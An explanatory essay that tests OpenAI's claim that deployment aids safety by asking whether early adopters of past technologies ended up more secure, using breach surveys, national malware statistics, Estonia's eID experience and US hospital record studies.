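# Did early adopters of technology end up more secure than late adopters?

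## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

An early adopter is a country, organisation or person that takes up a technology before most comparable others, and a late adopter does so after them. The gap can be long. Mukoyama (2003), in *A Theory of Technology Diffusion*, quotes an older finding that technologies such as by-product coke ovens took twenty years or more to go from their first successful commercial use to installation at every major firm. Research on adoption is mostly about productivity, but the internet, electronic records, cloud computing and mobile phones also raise a question of security, because each gave outsiders new ways to steal data or stop work. Early adopters have had longer to practise, but they had nobody to copy when they made their mistakes, while late adopters could learn by watching them.

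The question now matters for artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defends releasing its systems early and widely, partly by arguing that using them teaches people how to make them safe. We can check, at least in principle, whether using older technologies had that effect.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker could exploit. A breach occurs when an attack or accident opens data or systems to someone with no right to them. Exposure is how much an organisation has that an attacker could reach or an employee could leak, including its systems, records, users and connections. When an accounting firm moves its files from a locked cabinet to a server that staff can reach from home, its exposure rises sharply. If the server still has its factory password, that is a vulnerability, and if a stranger uses the password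 to log in and copy the files, that is a breach. A firm can have high exposure but few breaches because it defends itself well, or a serious vulnerability but no breach because nobody has looked for it.

### OpenAI's version of the claim

Learning by deploying is the claim that putting a technology into real use builds the competence to make it safe and keep it safe. OpenAI has twice explained its version at length.

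In June 2020 OpenAI began to give outside developers and researchers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs call the model. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) said that putting the models into use had taught the company much more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Its main example was misuse that the company had not expected. OpenAI had prepared above all for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products.

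This lesson came from a cautious deployment, in which OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a private beta to a small number of users. It reviewed what customers wanted to build, capped how much they could use, and dropped the waiting list only after it had more confidence in its ability to detect misuse. This is called staged release, which means giving a system to a limited group first and widening access as evidence comes in. The 2022 account supports staged release better than it supports release to everybody at once.

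By 2025 OpenAI had a theory to support this practice. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. In the discontinuous view, toy systems give way to world-changing ones at a single moment, so the safe course is to treat today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In the continuous view, each system is one more point in a series, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now takes the continuous view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

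A good deal hangs on the continuity. If the next system differs sharply from the present one, lessons from the present one may not carry over, and OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also foresees risks that would lead it to confine a model to trusted users or a controlled setting. Critics have objections of their own, to the premise and to the conclusion. But even on the company's own terms there are three claims here, about three different learners:

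- The developer, who makes the technology, learns. OpenAI watches what people do with a model, finds faults and misuse that its own tests missed, and corrects the next model and the rules around it.
- The adopter, who uses the technology, learns. The 2022 account calls first-hand experience "invaluable for understanding their capabilities and implications", and people with that understanding presumably use the systems more safely.
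- Society adapts. A gradual series of releases gives everyone else time to change habits and rules before something more powerful arrives.

Any of these can hold without the others. A developer can repair its product every month while its customers go on choosing bad passwords. Customers can become expert at running a product that its developer neglects. The developer's learning, which is what OpenAI documents best, gives no particular advantage to early adopters. If the developer learns from its first customers and repairs the product, whoever buys last gets the best version. Economists call this a spillover, because one party does the work of learning and others benefit with little or no effort. Strong evidence that developers learn could therefore be evidence against early adopters ending up more secure.

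### Arrow, Rosenberg and the yellow circuit boards

The idea is an old one in economics. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, tried to explain technical progress, which growth theorists had until then treated as something that simply happened over time. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts that Arrow used a 1936 finding by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright. The labour hours needed to build the Nth airframe followed the curve bN^(−1/3), where b is the number of hours needed for the first. Each doubling of output thus cut the labour per airframe by about a fifth, and the thousandth airframe needed a tenth of the labour of the first. Similarly, output per worker-hour at the Horndal ironworks in Sweden rose by close to 2% a year during fifteen years without new investment.

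Wright's curve seems to suggest that these workers learned just by building more of the same thing. Arrow had also surveyed theories of learning and, on Geanakoplos's account, concluded from them that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Kazuhiro Mishina's later study of B-17 bomber production fits Arrow's reading, since the gains there were more closely related to changes in the production process than to the number of aircraft built. If Arrow was right, years since adoption are a poor measure of how much an organisation has learned. An organisation that has run the same server in the same way for a decade may have learned most of what it knows in the first year.

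Nathan Rosenberg extended the idea from factories to customers. *Learning by using* (1982) describes technological innovation as several distinct learning processes, at least one of which economists had not recognised, and focuses on the minor improvements that determine how much a major invention eventually yields. In the standard example, maintaining a given jet engine may cost only 30% as much after ten years in service as it did at first. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, cite this as a case of users' growing skill and understanding. Mukoyama reproduces Rosenberg's chart for a Pratt and Whitney engine and attributes the drop to the engines becoming more reliable. The same drop in cost could therefore come from adopters' learning or developers' improvements, and a falling breach rate is ambiguous in the same way.

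Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre wanted to know why people have to use a thing to find out what is wrong with it. They followed two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories, one to inspect dots of solder paste on circuit boards and one to place components on the dots. Through interviews they collected 27 problems that had shown up in the factories, seemed serious enough to repair, and had a known cause. Of these, 22 had surprised both developers and users. The placing machine, for instance, found its position with a camera and sometimes failed on boards that were light yellow. The sample boards the factory had sent the developers happened to be green, and nobody had thought to ask about colour.

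In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem existed while the engineers were designing the machine, and in 10 of those the designers had it. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste but tested with adhesive tape, because using solder would have meant complying with rules on hazardous materials. Components then slid off the soft mounds of real paste. The remaining 7 problems arose from changes that users or other engineers made after the machine was installed. Von Hippel and Tyre conclude that predicting problems is possible but takes a lot of work, since a circuit board has a great many properties and almost any of them might matter. Designers put more effort into prediction where failure would be more serious, as in nuclear power plants.

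This is about as good as the micro-level evidence for learning by deploying gets, and it covers only two machines in one company. In the factory, people learned from using the machines because when something went wrong, the machine stopped and somebody complained. Security may differ, because a thief who copies a database leaves the original in place, and the owner may notice nothing for months, or ever. The 7 late problems are also a worrying precedent. Von Hippel and Tyre argue that where other people keep changing the environment, designers "can never get it right" once and for all. In the factory, those people were colleagues trying to improve production, whereas an attacker changes the environment to make the defences fail.

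Economists have also modeled who would adopt first if users differ in skill. In Mukoyama's model, each user has a skill level s, each machine has an error rate θ, and a user can profit from the machine only if s is at least mθ, where m is a fixed number. A new machine has many errors, so only the most skilled users buy it. The producer learns from their experience and invests in research, which lowers θ and allows less skilled users to adopt. Early users' experience reaches later ones only through the producer. *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, a study of business computing, describes another route. Firms put off adopting a complex technology until they have the know-how to run it, and meanwhile consultants and service bureaus appear that make the know-how easier to get. In both accounts, late adopters are less skilled than early ones and have an easier job.

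### Three comparisons, and the one that is missing

The simplest way to test whether adopters improve with experience is to follow the same organisations over time and compare their breaches before and after adoption, or in the first and fifth years of use. This comparison can easily mislead, because other things also change over those years. Attackers may get better tools, the vendor may fix flaws, and a new law may require organisations to report breaches.

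Comparing adopters with non-adopters over the same period addresses some of this, since both groups face the same attackers and laws. But it measures the effect of having the technology. If organisations with electronic files suffer more breaches than organisations still on paper, the files are a risk, but that doesn't show whether it was wiser to adopt them in 1998 or in 2008.

Only a cohort comparison can show who ended up more secure. It compares early adopters with late ones, either on the same date or after the same number of years of use. It is the rarest of the three in the literature, largely because it needs records that begin before the late adopters arrive and count the same thing throughout. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the latest in one of the more careful series on breaches,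 but it could not support such a comparison. The series goes back only to fieldwork in November 2015, by which time most businesses had long been online. It also has no non-adopters, because businesses with no IT or online presence are ineligible. Earlier government surveys, from 2012 to 2015, relied on a self-selected online sample weighted towards large firms, and DSIT rules out any comparison with them in its technical report.

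### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how the cohorts are compared. In a group of 100 early adopters, 10 suffer a breach in their first year. The rate then falls by 20% a year as they learn, to 8 in the second year and 6.4 in the third. Another 100 organisations wait five years, learn from the early group's troubles and start with better habits. Only 5 of them suffer a breach in their first year, but their rate then falls by just 10% a year.

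After n years of use, the early group's yearly breach rate is 10 × 0.8ⁿ per cent and the late group's is 5 × 0.9ⁿ per cent. Ten years after the early group began, n is 10 for the early group and 5 for the late group.

| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate now, ten years after the early group began | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Breach rate after five years of use | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Breaches so far | 45 | 20 |
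| Breaches per 100 organisation-years of use | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The early group is clearly more secure now, but it has been harmed more overall, with more than twice as many breaches. Anyone arguing for or against early adoption could cite whichever measure supports their side.

The second row shows that after equal experience the late group is slightly ahead, so the early group's present lead comes entirely from having had five more years. From the seventh year of use, the early group's faster learning would put it slightly ahead on this measure too. The last row shows that much of the difference in total harm also comes from longer use, since the early group has used the technology for 1,000 organisation-years and the late group for 500. Whether the 24 extra breaches were worth it depends on how much people valued five more years of the technology and how bad the breaches were, neither of which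 is in the table.

The result also depends on how many years are counted. If both curves continue indefinitely, both totals approach 50 breaches (10 ÷ 0.2 for the early group and 5 ÷ 0.1 for the late group). The early group's total stays higher, but the gap shrinks to almost nothing. If the late group improves by 8% a year instead of 10%, its total approaches 62.5 and passes the early group's about 25 years after the early group began. A change in learning rate too small for any breach survey to detect reliably can therefore change which group has more breaches in total.

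The late group also started well because it could learn from the early group. If it had lacked those lessons and followed the early group's path, it would have had about 34 breaches in its first five years instead of 20. Waiting helps because others adopt first, so it would be a poor policy for everyone to follow at once.

Assuming that breach rates fall by a constant percentage each year is a simplification, but it has some basis. Mukoyama (2005), in *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, modelled a producer that learns from its users' experience and found that quality improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. The model doesn't include attackers, though, and real breach rates can rise again when attackers find a new method.

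### Why breach counts mislead

Large British businesses look less secure than small ones. In the DSIT survey, 69% of large and 65% of medium businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 46% of small businesses and 42% of micro businesses, the smallest class. Yet 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with only 21% of micro businesses. Read as cause and effect, these figures would imply that planning for breaches causes them.

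Part of the explanation is that a large business has more inboxes, systems and suppliers, and so more places where something can go wrong. Another part is probably detection. As DSIT points out, organisations can report only the breaches they have detected, and a firm that monitors its network will detect more. A firm that starts monitoring may well record more breaches even if it has no more intruders than before. This is a particular problem for a study of learning, because experienced adopters ought to get better at noticing breaches, and an organisation that does so can appear less secure as a result.

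Among businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Counts from regulators or the police therefore miss many breaches, and they change when disclosure laws change. If a new law raised disclosure from 40% to 80%, recorded breaches would double even if the real number stayed the same. Early adopters who spent years under the old rules will have a clean record for those years because nobody recorded breaches. DSIT also suspects that firms with serious incidents may be less willing to take part in its survey, though it has no direct evidence of this.

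A test must also settle what to count. The DSIT percentages cover attacks as well as breaches, and 51% of the affected businesses experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to trick the recipient. The median reported cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The choice of measure also affects how much security appears to have improved. In the information and communication sector, the share of businesses with a breach or attack changed little from one year to the next, from 69% to 63%, while the share that fell victim to a cyber crime nearly halved, from 43% to 22%. DSIT suggests that the fall in cyber crime may reflect stronger defences, which is reasonable, but a change over one year is limited evidence.

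Attackers also tend to go where the money and the users are, so a technology that few people have may be safe for a while. Early adopters could then have few breaches for several years and more once the technology becomes popular, regardless of what they have learned about security. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as though they had failed to learn.

Finally, early adopters were different to begin with. Mukoyama relies on a study of American plants by Doms, Dunne and Troske, which found that plants with highly paid workforces were more likely to adopt new technologies, and that their workforces did not change after adoption. If skilled organisations adopt first, and skill also prevents breaches, early adopters will have fewer breaches even if adopting early taught them nothing. This kind of selection effect can also make early adopters look less secure, if large organisations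 adopt first and have more breaches because of their size.

These distortions can reverse a study's results. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple statistical relationships produce spurious results in which more security spending, or installing updates, goes with more break-ins. The spending result arises because organisations under heavier attack spend more. Once researchers allow for threat and exposure, indicators of security do help to explain which organisations fall victim, especially when a study uses several indicators at once. The review describes as contested even the supposed rise in the frequency of data breaches.

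### Matching and difference-in-differences

Matching is one of two common ways researchers allow for such differences, and it deals with the ones they can see. For each early adopter, they look for a late adopter of about the same size, wealth and line of business, and compare only within the pairs. A regional bank that went online in 1997 is paired with a similar bank that went online in 2004, and a village shop is left out because it resembles neither. Matching doesn't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the later bank waited because its manager worried about security, comparing the two will still mislead.

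Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the yearly breach rate rises from 4% to 7% among organisations that adopt a system, and from 3% to 5% among similar organisations that don't. (These figures are invented too.) The adopters' rate rose by 3 points, but 2 of those points would probably have come anyway, since the non-adopters' rate rose by 2. That leaves 1 point to attribute to the system. The method accounts for the adopters' higher starting rate, but it assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel if nobody had adopted. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years. The method does not correct for better detection. If the new system also logs intrusions that the old one never recorded, the extra detections will look like extra breaches.

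Learning also biases the estimate when early adopters serve as the comparison group for late ones. In the worked example, the late group's rate rises from zero to 5% in the year it adopts. Over the same two years, the early group's rate falls from 4.1% to 3.3% because it is still learning. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of adoption is therefore 5.8 points, when the true effect is 5. Comparing new adopters only with organisations that have not yet adopted avoids this problem, but no such organisations remain when the last group adopts.

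## Did countries that went online early end up with cleaner computers?

Microsoft has counted infected computers the same way in more than a hundred countries, some of which went online years before others. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which comes with Windows updates, ran on more than 600 million machines each month in the early 2010s. The tool checks for common kinds of malware, software written to spy on a computer, damage it or take it over. Microsoft defines a country's infection rate as the number of computers cleaned per 1,000 runs of the tool, so 200 computers cleaned in 50,000 runs would be a rate of 4.

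Victims don't have to notice an infection or admit to it, which removes the worst problem with breach surveys. But Microsoft's tool still has to detect it. In South Korea, detections rose by more than 300% in three months of 2012 because the tool had started recognising two more variants of malware.

### Microsoft's paradox

Microsoft's *Linking Cybersecurity Policy and Performance* (2013) compared infection rates in 105 countries with more than 80 social and economic indicators, and built a statistical model from 34 of them, such as income, literacy and the rule of law. The Security Ledger summarized the result as rich countries having less malware. Microsoft's malware removal tool cleaned about 5 computers per 1,000 in the cleanest countries and 18 in the worst, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Globally, high-malware regions have less broadband*. The cleanest countries also had more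 computers per head, more broadband and less software piracy. Rich countries mostly went online first, so either early adoption or wealth could explain this pattern.

Microsoft then compared each country's infection rate with the rate the model predicted. It used the name Maximizers for countries that did better than predicted, Aspirants for those that did about as well as predicted, and Seekers for those that did worse. Most Seekers were developing countries.

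*The Cybersecurity Risk Paradox*, a 2014 follow-up study by Burt, Nicholas and colleagues, compared infection rates in 2011 and 2012. The mean for all countries fell from 11.2 to 9.2, but the mean for Seekers fell only from 18.2 to 17.6. Most Seekers improved, and their median fell from 17.3 to 14.5. Their mean hardly moved because infections rose in the remaining third, presumably by a lot in some countries.

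Burt and colleagues then correlated countries' digital access in 2011 with the change in their infection rates over the next year. The table shows these correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A positive figure means that countries with more access tended to do worse.

| Access in 2011 | Maximizers | Seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure servers per million people | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Broadband | −0.33 | 0.68 |
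| Mobile internet | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Ownership of internet-enabled PCs | −0.34 | 0.20 |

The paradox in the title is that more access was associated with falling infection in mature countries and rising infection in less mature ones. Burt and colleagues suggest that countries at first put people online faster than they learn to protect them, until they reach a "tipping point" of digital maturity where they have learned enough for further access to reduce malware. If so, the countries that went online early would have learned to protect people by deploying the technology, and would already be past the stage where more access increases malware.

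The evidence for this is thin. Burt and colleagues present the tipping point as a hypothesis and never estimate where it lies, so a government could not tell from the study whether it was past the point or decades short of it. The hypothesis is about what happens to a country as its access grows, but the table compares different countries over a single year. Microsoft had grouped those countries by how their infections compared with its prediction, not by how much access they had. India, one of the paper's case studies, fits the hypothesis badly. Its broadband penetration was 1.1%, against an average of 14%, and its access was growing, yet its infection rate fell from 15.0 to 11.8.

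The results for secure servers also conflict with the paper's description of the correlations in mature countries as negative. Secure servers, which encrypt their connections, were the only measure of access that Burt and colleagues kept in their model of the Seekers, and they had the strongest effect. But their correlation with rising infection is positive among Maximizers too, at 0.19, so it does not reverse. That 0.19 may be noise. If so, the 0.20 for PC ownership among Seekers may be noise as well, since with only 27 countries a correlation of that size is indistinguishable from zero.

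The Seekers' figures for broadband and mobile internet are too large to dismiss in this way, but access may not explain them. Countries with more broadband also differ in wealth and institutions, and regime stability and regulatory quality both helped predict which Seekers improved.

Countries singled out for unusually high infection rates tend to drift back towards the average. This statistical artefact should have made the Seekers improve faster than everyone else, so it doesn't explain why they fell further behind.

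### Other counts of infected machines

Garg and Camp (2017), in *Macroeconomic Analysis of Malware*, used Microsoft's 2011 figures for 119 countries. Of the factors they examined, broadband subscriptions per 100 people had the strongest correlation with infection, at −0.58. They then put nine factors into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Together the factors explained about 43% of the variation between countries, but none was individually significant at the 5% level, which often happens when factors rise and fall together. Countries with more broadband tended to have cleaner computers, but we can't tell whether broadband, income or good government was responsible.

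Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues (2016) came closest to retesting the paradox in *National-level risk assessment*. They used the same Microsoft tool, but only on computers without working antivirus software, over four months of 2014. On average, 10% of these computers were infected in developed countries, 26% in newly industrialised ones and 38% in developing ones. Faster broadband was associated with lower infection rates in developed countries and higher rates in newly industrialised ones, much as Microsoft's paradox would predict. They tentatively suggest that a good connection helps people keep their computers updated, but also helps attackers reach computers that nobody updates.

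Other results fit a general tipping point less well. Countries with higher-capacity international links had less infection in both groups. Larger economies had more infection among developed countries and less among newly industrialised ones, the reverse of the pattern for broadband speed. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues also had to leave the number of people online out of their main model because it was too closely tied to the other factors. Since the paradox is about that number, their results support only a claim similar to Microsoft's.

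The Conficker worm provides a check that doesn't depend on Microsoft's tool. It began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Each day, infected computers contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Defenders took over the addresses and logged the computers that contacted them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these logs to track infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014.

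At its peak, Conficker infected as few as 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries and over 1% in others. Asghari and colleagues compared countries one standard deviation below and above the average for digital development and for piracy, after adjusting for how many people ran vulnerable versions of Windows. Peaks were 2.2 times as high in countries with low digital development as in those with high development, and 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy.

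Piracy may matter so much because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable the copy. Microsoft's removal tool comes with those updates, so it probably missed many infections in countries where piracy is common. If this explanation of piracy's effect is right, the cleaner countries owed much of their advantage to patches. Anyone who accepted the updates could benefit from what Microsoft had learned, even in a country that had just come online.

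Countries with high peaks of Conficker infection did not tend to clean up more slowly, although we would expect them to if other countries had learned from experience. Belarus, whose peak was well above the median, cleaned up fastest. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year. Germany, Japan and several other countries had national centres to help people clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which means that its victims were slower than average to replace their computers.

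### Clean computers are not the same as security

A country can have clean computers and still face many attacks. Mezzour's *Global Variation in Attack Encounters and Hosting* used data from about 10 million customers of the security company Symantec and found that web attacks and fake applications were most prominent in Western Europe and North America. Wealthier and technically more sophisticated countries faced more attacks, probably because attackers expected to earn more there. Infection rates in these countries were nonetheless low, which suggests that they had better defences than other countries, by a wider margin than infection counts alone show.

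In 2014, Finland had one of the lowest malware rates in the world, with 3.6% of unprotected computers infected. But Dell'Anna and Dumitru (2025), in *Which EU country's businesses suffer the most business IT incidents?*, report a more recent Eurostat survey in which 42% of Finnish businesses had suffered an incident, the highest share in the European Union. Austria had the lowest, at 11.5%, followed by Bulgaria at 12.1%, according to EUbusiness, which dates the incidents to 2023. The survey also counts outages and relies on firms noticing and reporting what went wrong, so Finland's high share may reflect firms that depend more on their systems or watch them more closely. Finnish firms may also have more incidents than firms elsewhere.

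These studies all measure outcomes, however imperfectly, whereas the Global Cybersecurity Index, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, scores countries on their policies in five areas (laws, technical measures, organisation, training and international cooperation). Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had fewer infections, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for schooling, antivirus use and other factors. A weak relationship reappeared when they looked at developed and developing countries separately. A high rank in such an index is therefore poor evidence that a country's computers are safe.

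### Estonia

Estonia is the usual example of an early adopter that did well. It began issuing electronic identity cards in 2002, and by 2017, 98% of Estonians had one, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). They used the cards to vote, transfer money and collect prescriptions.

Estonia's first national crisis online came in the spring of 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic, making many unreachable. Such denial-of-service attacks block a service without necessarily stealing anything. Estonia adopted a national cybersecurity strategy the next year and later organised a volunteer cyber defence unit. NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2008, though Estonia had proposed it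 before the attacks.

Estonia now withstands such attacks fairly well. *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026), a report by the state's Information System Authority (RIA), counts a record 756 of them in 2025. Just under a hundred, or about 13%, had any effect, compared with nearly 20% in the past. This is evidence of improvement, but the improvement need not come from Estonia's own experience, because the country evidently relies on services that a latecomer can buy too. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* describes how a fault at Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attack, took the sites of the parliament, the government and the police offline.

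A flaw in the identity card caused the second crisis. Each card held a private key, a secret number that proves who is signing or logging in, and a matching public key that anyone may see. On 30 August 2017, researchers told RIA that someone with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one on cards with a certain chip, and then impersonate the owner. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

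Estonia's fifteen years of experience had not prevented this. The chip came from Infineon, a multinational supplier, and Estonia had begun issuing the affected cards only in October 2014. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concedes that the expected warnings from the vendor and from international channels had failed.

The earlier investment did help with the repair. Estonia had built a way for people to update their cards from home, and the cards already contained alternative cryptographic software to switch to. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates that made 760,000 cards valid online. About a month later, people had updated some 330,000 cards, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that the authorities knew of no case in which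 anyone had abused the flaw.

Estonia also needed a quick repair more than most countries did, because nearly 5,000 services accepted the card and most of them could no longer fall back on paper and a handwritten signature. One electronic alternative, the phone-based Mobile-ID, already existed, but it had only 160,000 users even after gaining 26,000 by December 2017. In 2018 RIA reported that work on further alternatives was under way. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, also describes a separate manufacturing fault in the card that in one case exposed a private key completely.

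Estonia's totals have since become much worse. RIA recorded 2,672 incidents with an impact in 2022 and 10,185 in 2025. Of the 2025 incidents, 4,524 were fraud, 2,809 were phishing and only 298 involved malware. The Estonian language used to hinder foreign scammers, and RIA attributes part of the damage to the loss of this accidental defence. Foreign call centres have now recruited Estonian speakers, who pose as bank or health officials and persuade people to enter the PIN codes for their digital identity. After two decades of using digital identity, Estonians were used to typing those codes.

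Estonia shows that a country can go online early, depend heavily on its systems and recover from serious failures, but not that going early was the reason. Estonia is also small and has had a hostile neighbour to keep it alert. South Korea went online early too, and its banks remained tied for years to security software from the 1990s. A comparison with Estonia's neighbours is also inconclusive. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft ranked Estonia 63rd in the world for how often cyber activity affected the company's customers, and Latvia, which has no comparable reputation for digital government, 64th.

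The faulty chip offers a better comparison, because it was also in identity documents in Slovakia, Austria, Spain and several other countries. Those countries faced the same flaw in the same year, but had less experience relying on such cards. RIA says that Estonia was the only country able to update its cards remotely, and that other countries had to revoke certificates where Estonia could suspend them. But RIA is judging its own work, and revoking a card causes little disruption where few people use it online. A fair test would count how many people in each country lost a service they relied on, and for how long.

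## Did hospitals that adopted electronic records become safer with experience?

American hospitals allow a closer test than countries do, because thousands of them operate under the same federal law and most have reported in surveys when they stopped using paper records. An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results and prescriptions, which staff can open from a connected computer. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their use of these records, and the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a trade body, keeps a database of the systems they run. Since late 2009, hospitals have had to report any breach affecting 500 or more patients to the federal government, which publishes the details.

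The HITECH Act of 2009 gave US hospitals a strong reason to adopt electronic records at about the same time. It created a $27 billion programme that paid hospitals for using them from 2011. From 2015, hospitals in the Medicare part of the programme faced penalties if they did not meet its requirements, according to AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges Persist*. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2% a year before the programme and by 14.2% a year afterwards, the American Hospital Association (AHA) reported. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* puts the share of hospitals with electronic records at 9.4% in 2008 and 83.8% in 2015. Early adopters are therefore a small group compared with late adopters, many of which adopted when they did because of the money.

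### Adopters and hospitals still on paper

*How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* (Kim and Kwon, 2019) combined the two hospital databases with a public list of breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. It modelled how long each hospital went without a breach between 2005 and 2012. Hospitals with electronic records had 3.081 times the breach risk of those without them. Most of the extra risk came from accidents, such as an employee losing a flash drive of personal details. The extra risk was greater in larger hospitals.

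To reduce selection effects, Kim and Kwon looked at adoption that outside circumstances had encouraged, such as a high rate of adoption elsewhere in the hospital's state. This works only if those circumstances have no other effect on breaches, which is hard to be sure of. When they repeated the analysis with fewer of these circumstances, the estimate ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 times the risk, and the lowest figure was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. "About three times" is a fair summary, but the estimate is not precise enough to report to three decimal places.

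Having more components of an electronic record system, such as software for ordering drugs or writing up notes, did not by itself raise the risk. Kim and Kwon counted a hospital as an adopter if it said that its electronic records had replaced paper ones and combined information from several sources. Many hospitals owned much of the software without meeting that definition. The risk seems to have come from staff handling patients' data digitally all day, which gave them more chances to lose it or send it to the wrong person.

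This comparison of adopters with non-adopters can't show whether hospitals became safer with experience. The figure of 3.081 averages hospitals in their first year of use with hospitals in their fifth. It would be the same if the risk started at five times the level at hospitals using paper records and fell steadily, or if it started at zero and rose.

### The jump in 2010

Kim and Kwon counted 24 hospital breaches in 2008, 38 in 2009 and 96 in 2010. Hospitals are unlikely to have become that much more careless in a year. The federal list of breaches begins in October 2009, so 2010 was the first full year in which hospitals had to report. From 2009 to 2010, accidental breaches rose from 24 to 69 and malicious ones from 14 to 27, a pattern that the new duty to report could well have produced.

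The HITECH Act introduced both the duty to report breaches and the payments for adopting electronic records. Reported breaches and electronic records would therefore have risen together nationally even if the records had caused no breaches. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same year is more reliable, though hospitals with electronic records may have been better at counting the patients affected by a breach.

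The way researchers count breaches can affect the total even more than the law does. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, took most of their breaches from the same public list, but their total fell from 65 in 2009 to 52 in 2010. For 2006, they counted 202 breaches, while Kim and Kwon counted 25. Much of the gap is probably because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in it, reasoning that most chains kept a shared patient index. Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study of security spending did not do this, and found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, compared with the 515 that Angst and colleagues found.

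### Hospitals that certified their use of records

To collect the federal payments, a hospital had to attest that it was making "meaningful use" of its records, under standards that came in stages. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared the two groups' breaches by difference-in-differences. The result depended on the kind of breach:

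| Kind of breach | Soon after certification | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fell | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal and accidental | Rose | Fell |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

Of all the hospital studies, this before-and-after comparison with a control group comes closest to showing that adopters improved with experience. The accidents follow the pattern that learning by deploying would predict, with staff making more mistakes when they first have to use the records in earnest and fewer once they and their managers have found out where things go wrong.

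But certification brought obligations as well as practice. The HITECH Act paid providers for using electronic records "securely", as the University of Cincinnati Law Review's *The Double Edged Sword* (2016) explains, and hospitals had to set up systematic security procedures to attest. Those procedures could have reduced accidents once staff got used to them, in which case the improvement was partly due to regulation. Regulation also explains the trend in external breaches better than learning does. These breaches fell straight away, when the hospitals had the least experience, and then stopped falling, as one would expect if hospitals had tightened their defences to pass and then left them alone. The lack of any link with malicious insiders is less surprising, because employees who steal records already have permission to open them, and practice with the software does little to prevent such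 theft.

*Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (Zhang, Pang and Wattal, 2019) found a much smaller effect. It followed more than 4,500 hospitals from 2010 to 2014 and included certification as one of its control variables. Hospitals at the first stage were 1.1 percentage points more likely to suffer a breach in a given year. When Zhang and colleagues compared each hospital only with itself over time, the difference shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent danger of certification therefore came from the kind of hospital that certified. The result is compatible with Kwon and Johnson's, because Zhang and colleagues counted all breaches together, so a fall in hacking could have offset a rise in accidents.

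### Sharing records with other hospitals

It is also hard to separate the effects of rules and experience in health information exchanges, networks through which unrelated hospitals share patients' records. The study by Zhang and colleagues was mainly about these exchanges. In a later version of the study, summarised by the Fox School of Business, hospitals that joined an exchange became 35% less likely to have a breach, even though joining gives more people access to a hospital's data.

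Hospitals that joined exchanges also adopted more security software, and exchanges typically make members sign agreements to follow security rules and take responsibility for breaches. In the 2019 draft, the benefit appeared only at hospitals that already had at least five of ten common security tools. Hospitals outside the exchanges had slightly fewer breaches in regions where more neighbouring hospitals had joined. Zhang and colleagues think security practices spread from members to non-members, though some non-members may have been preparing to join.

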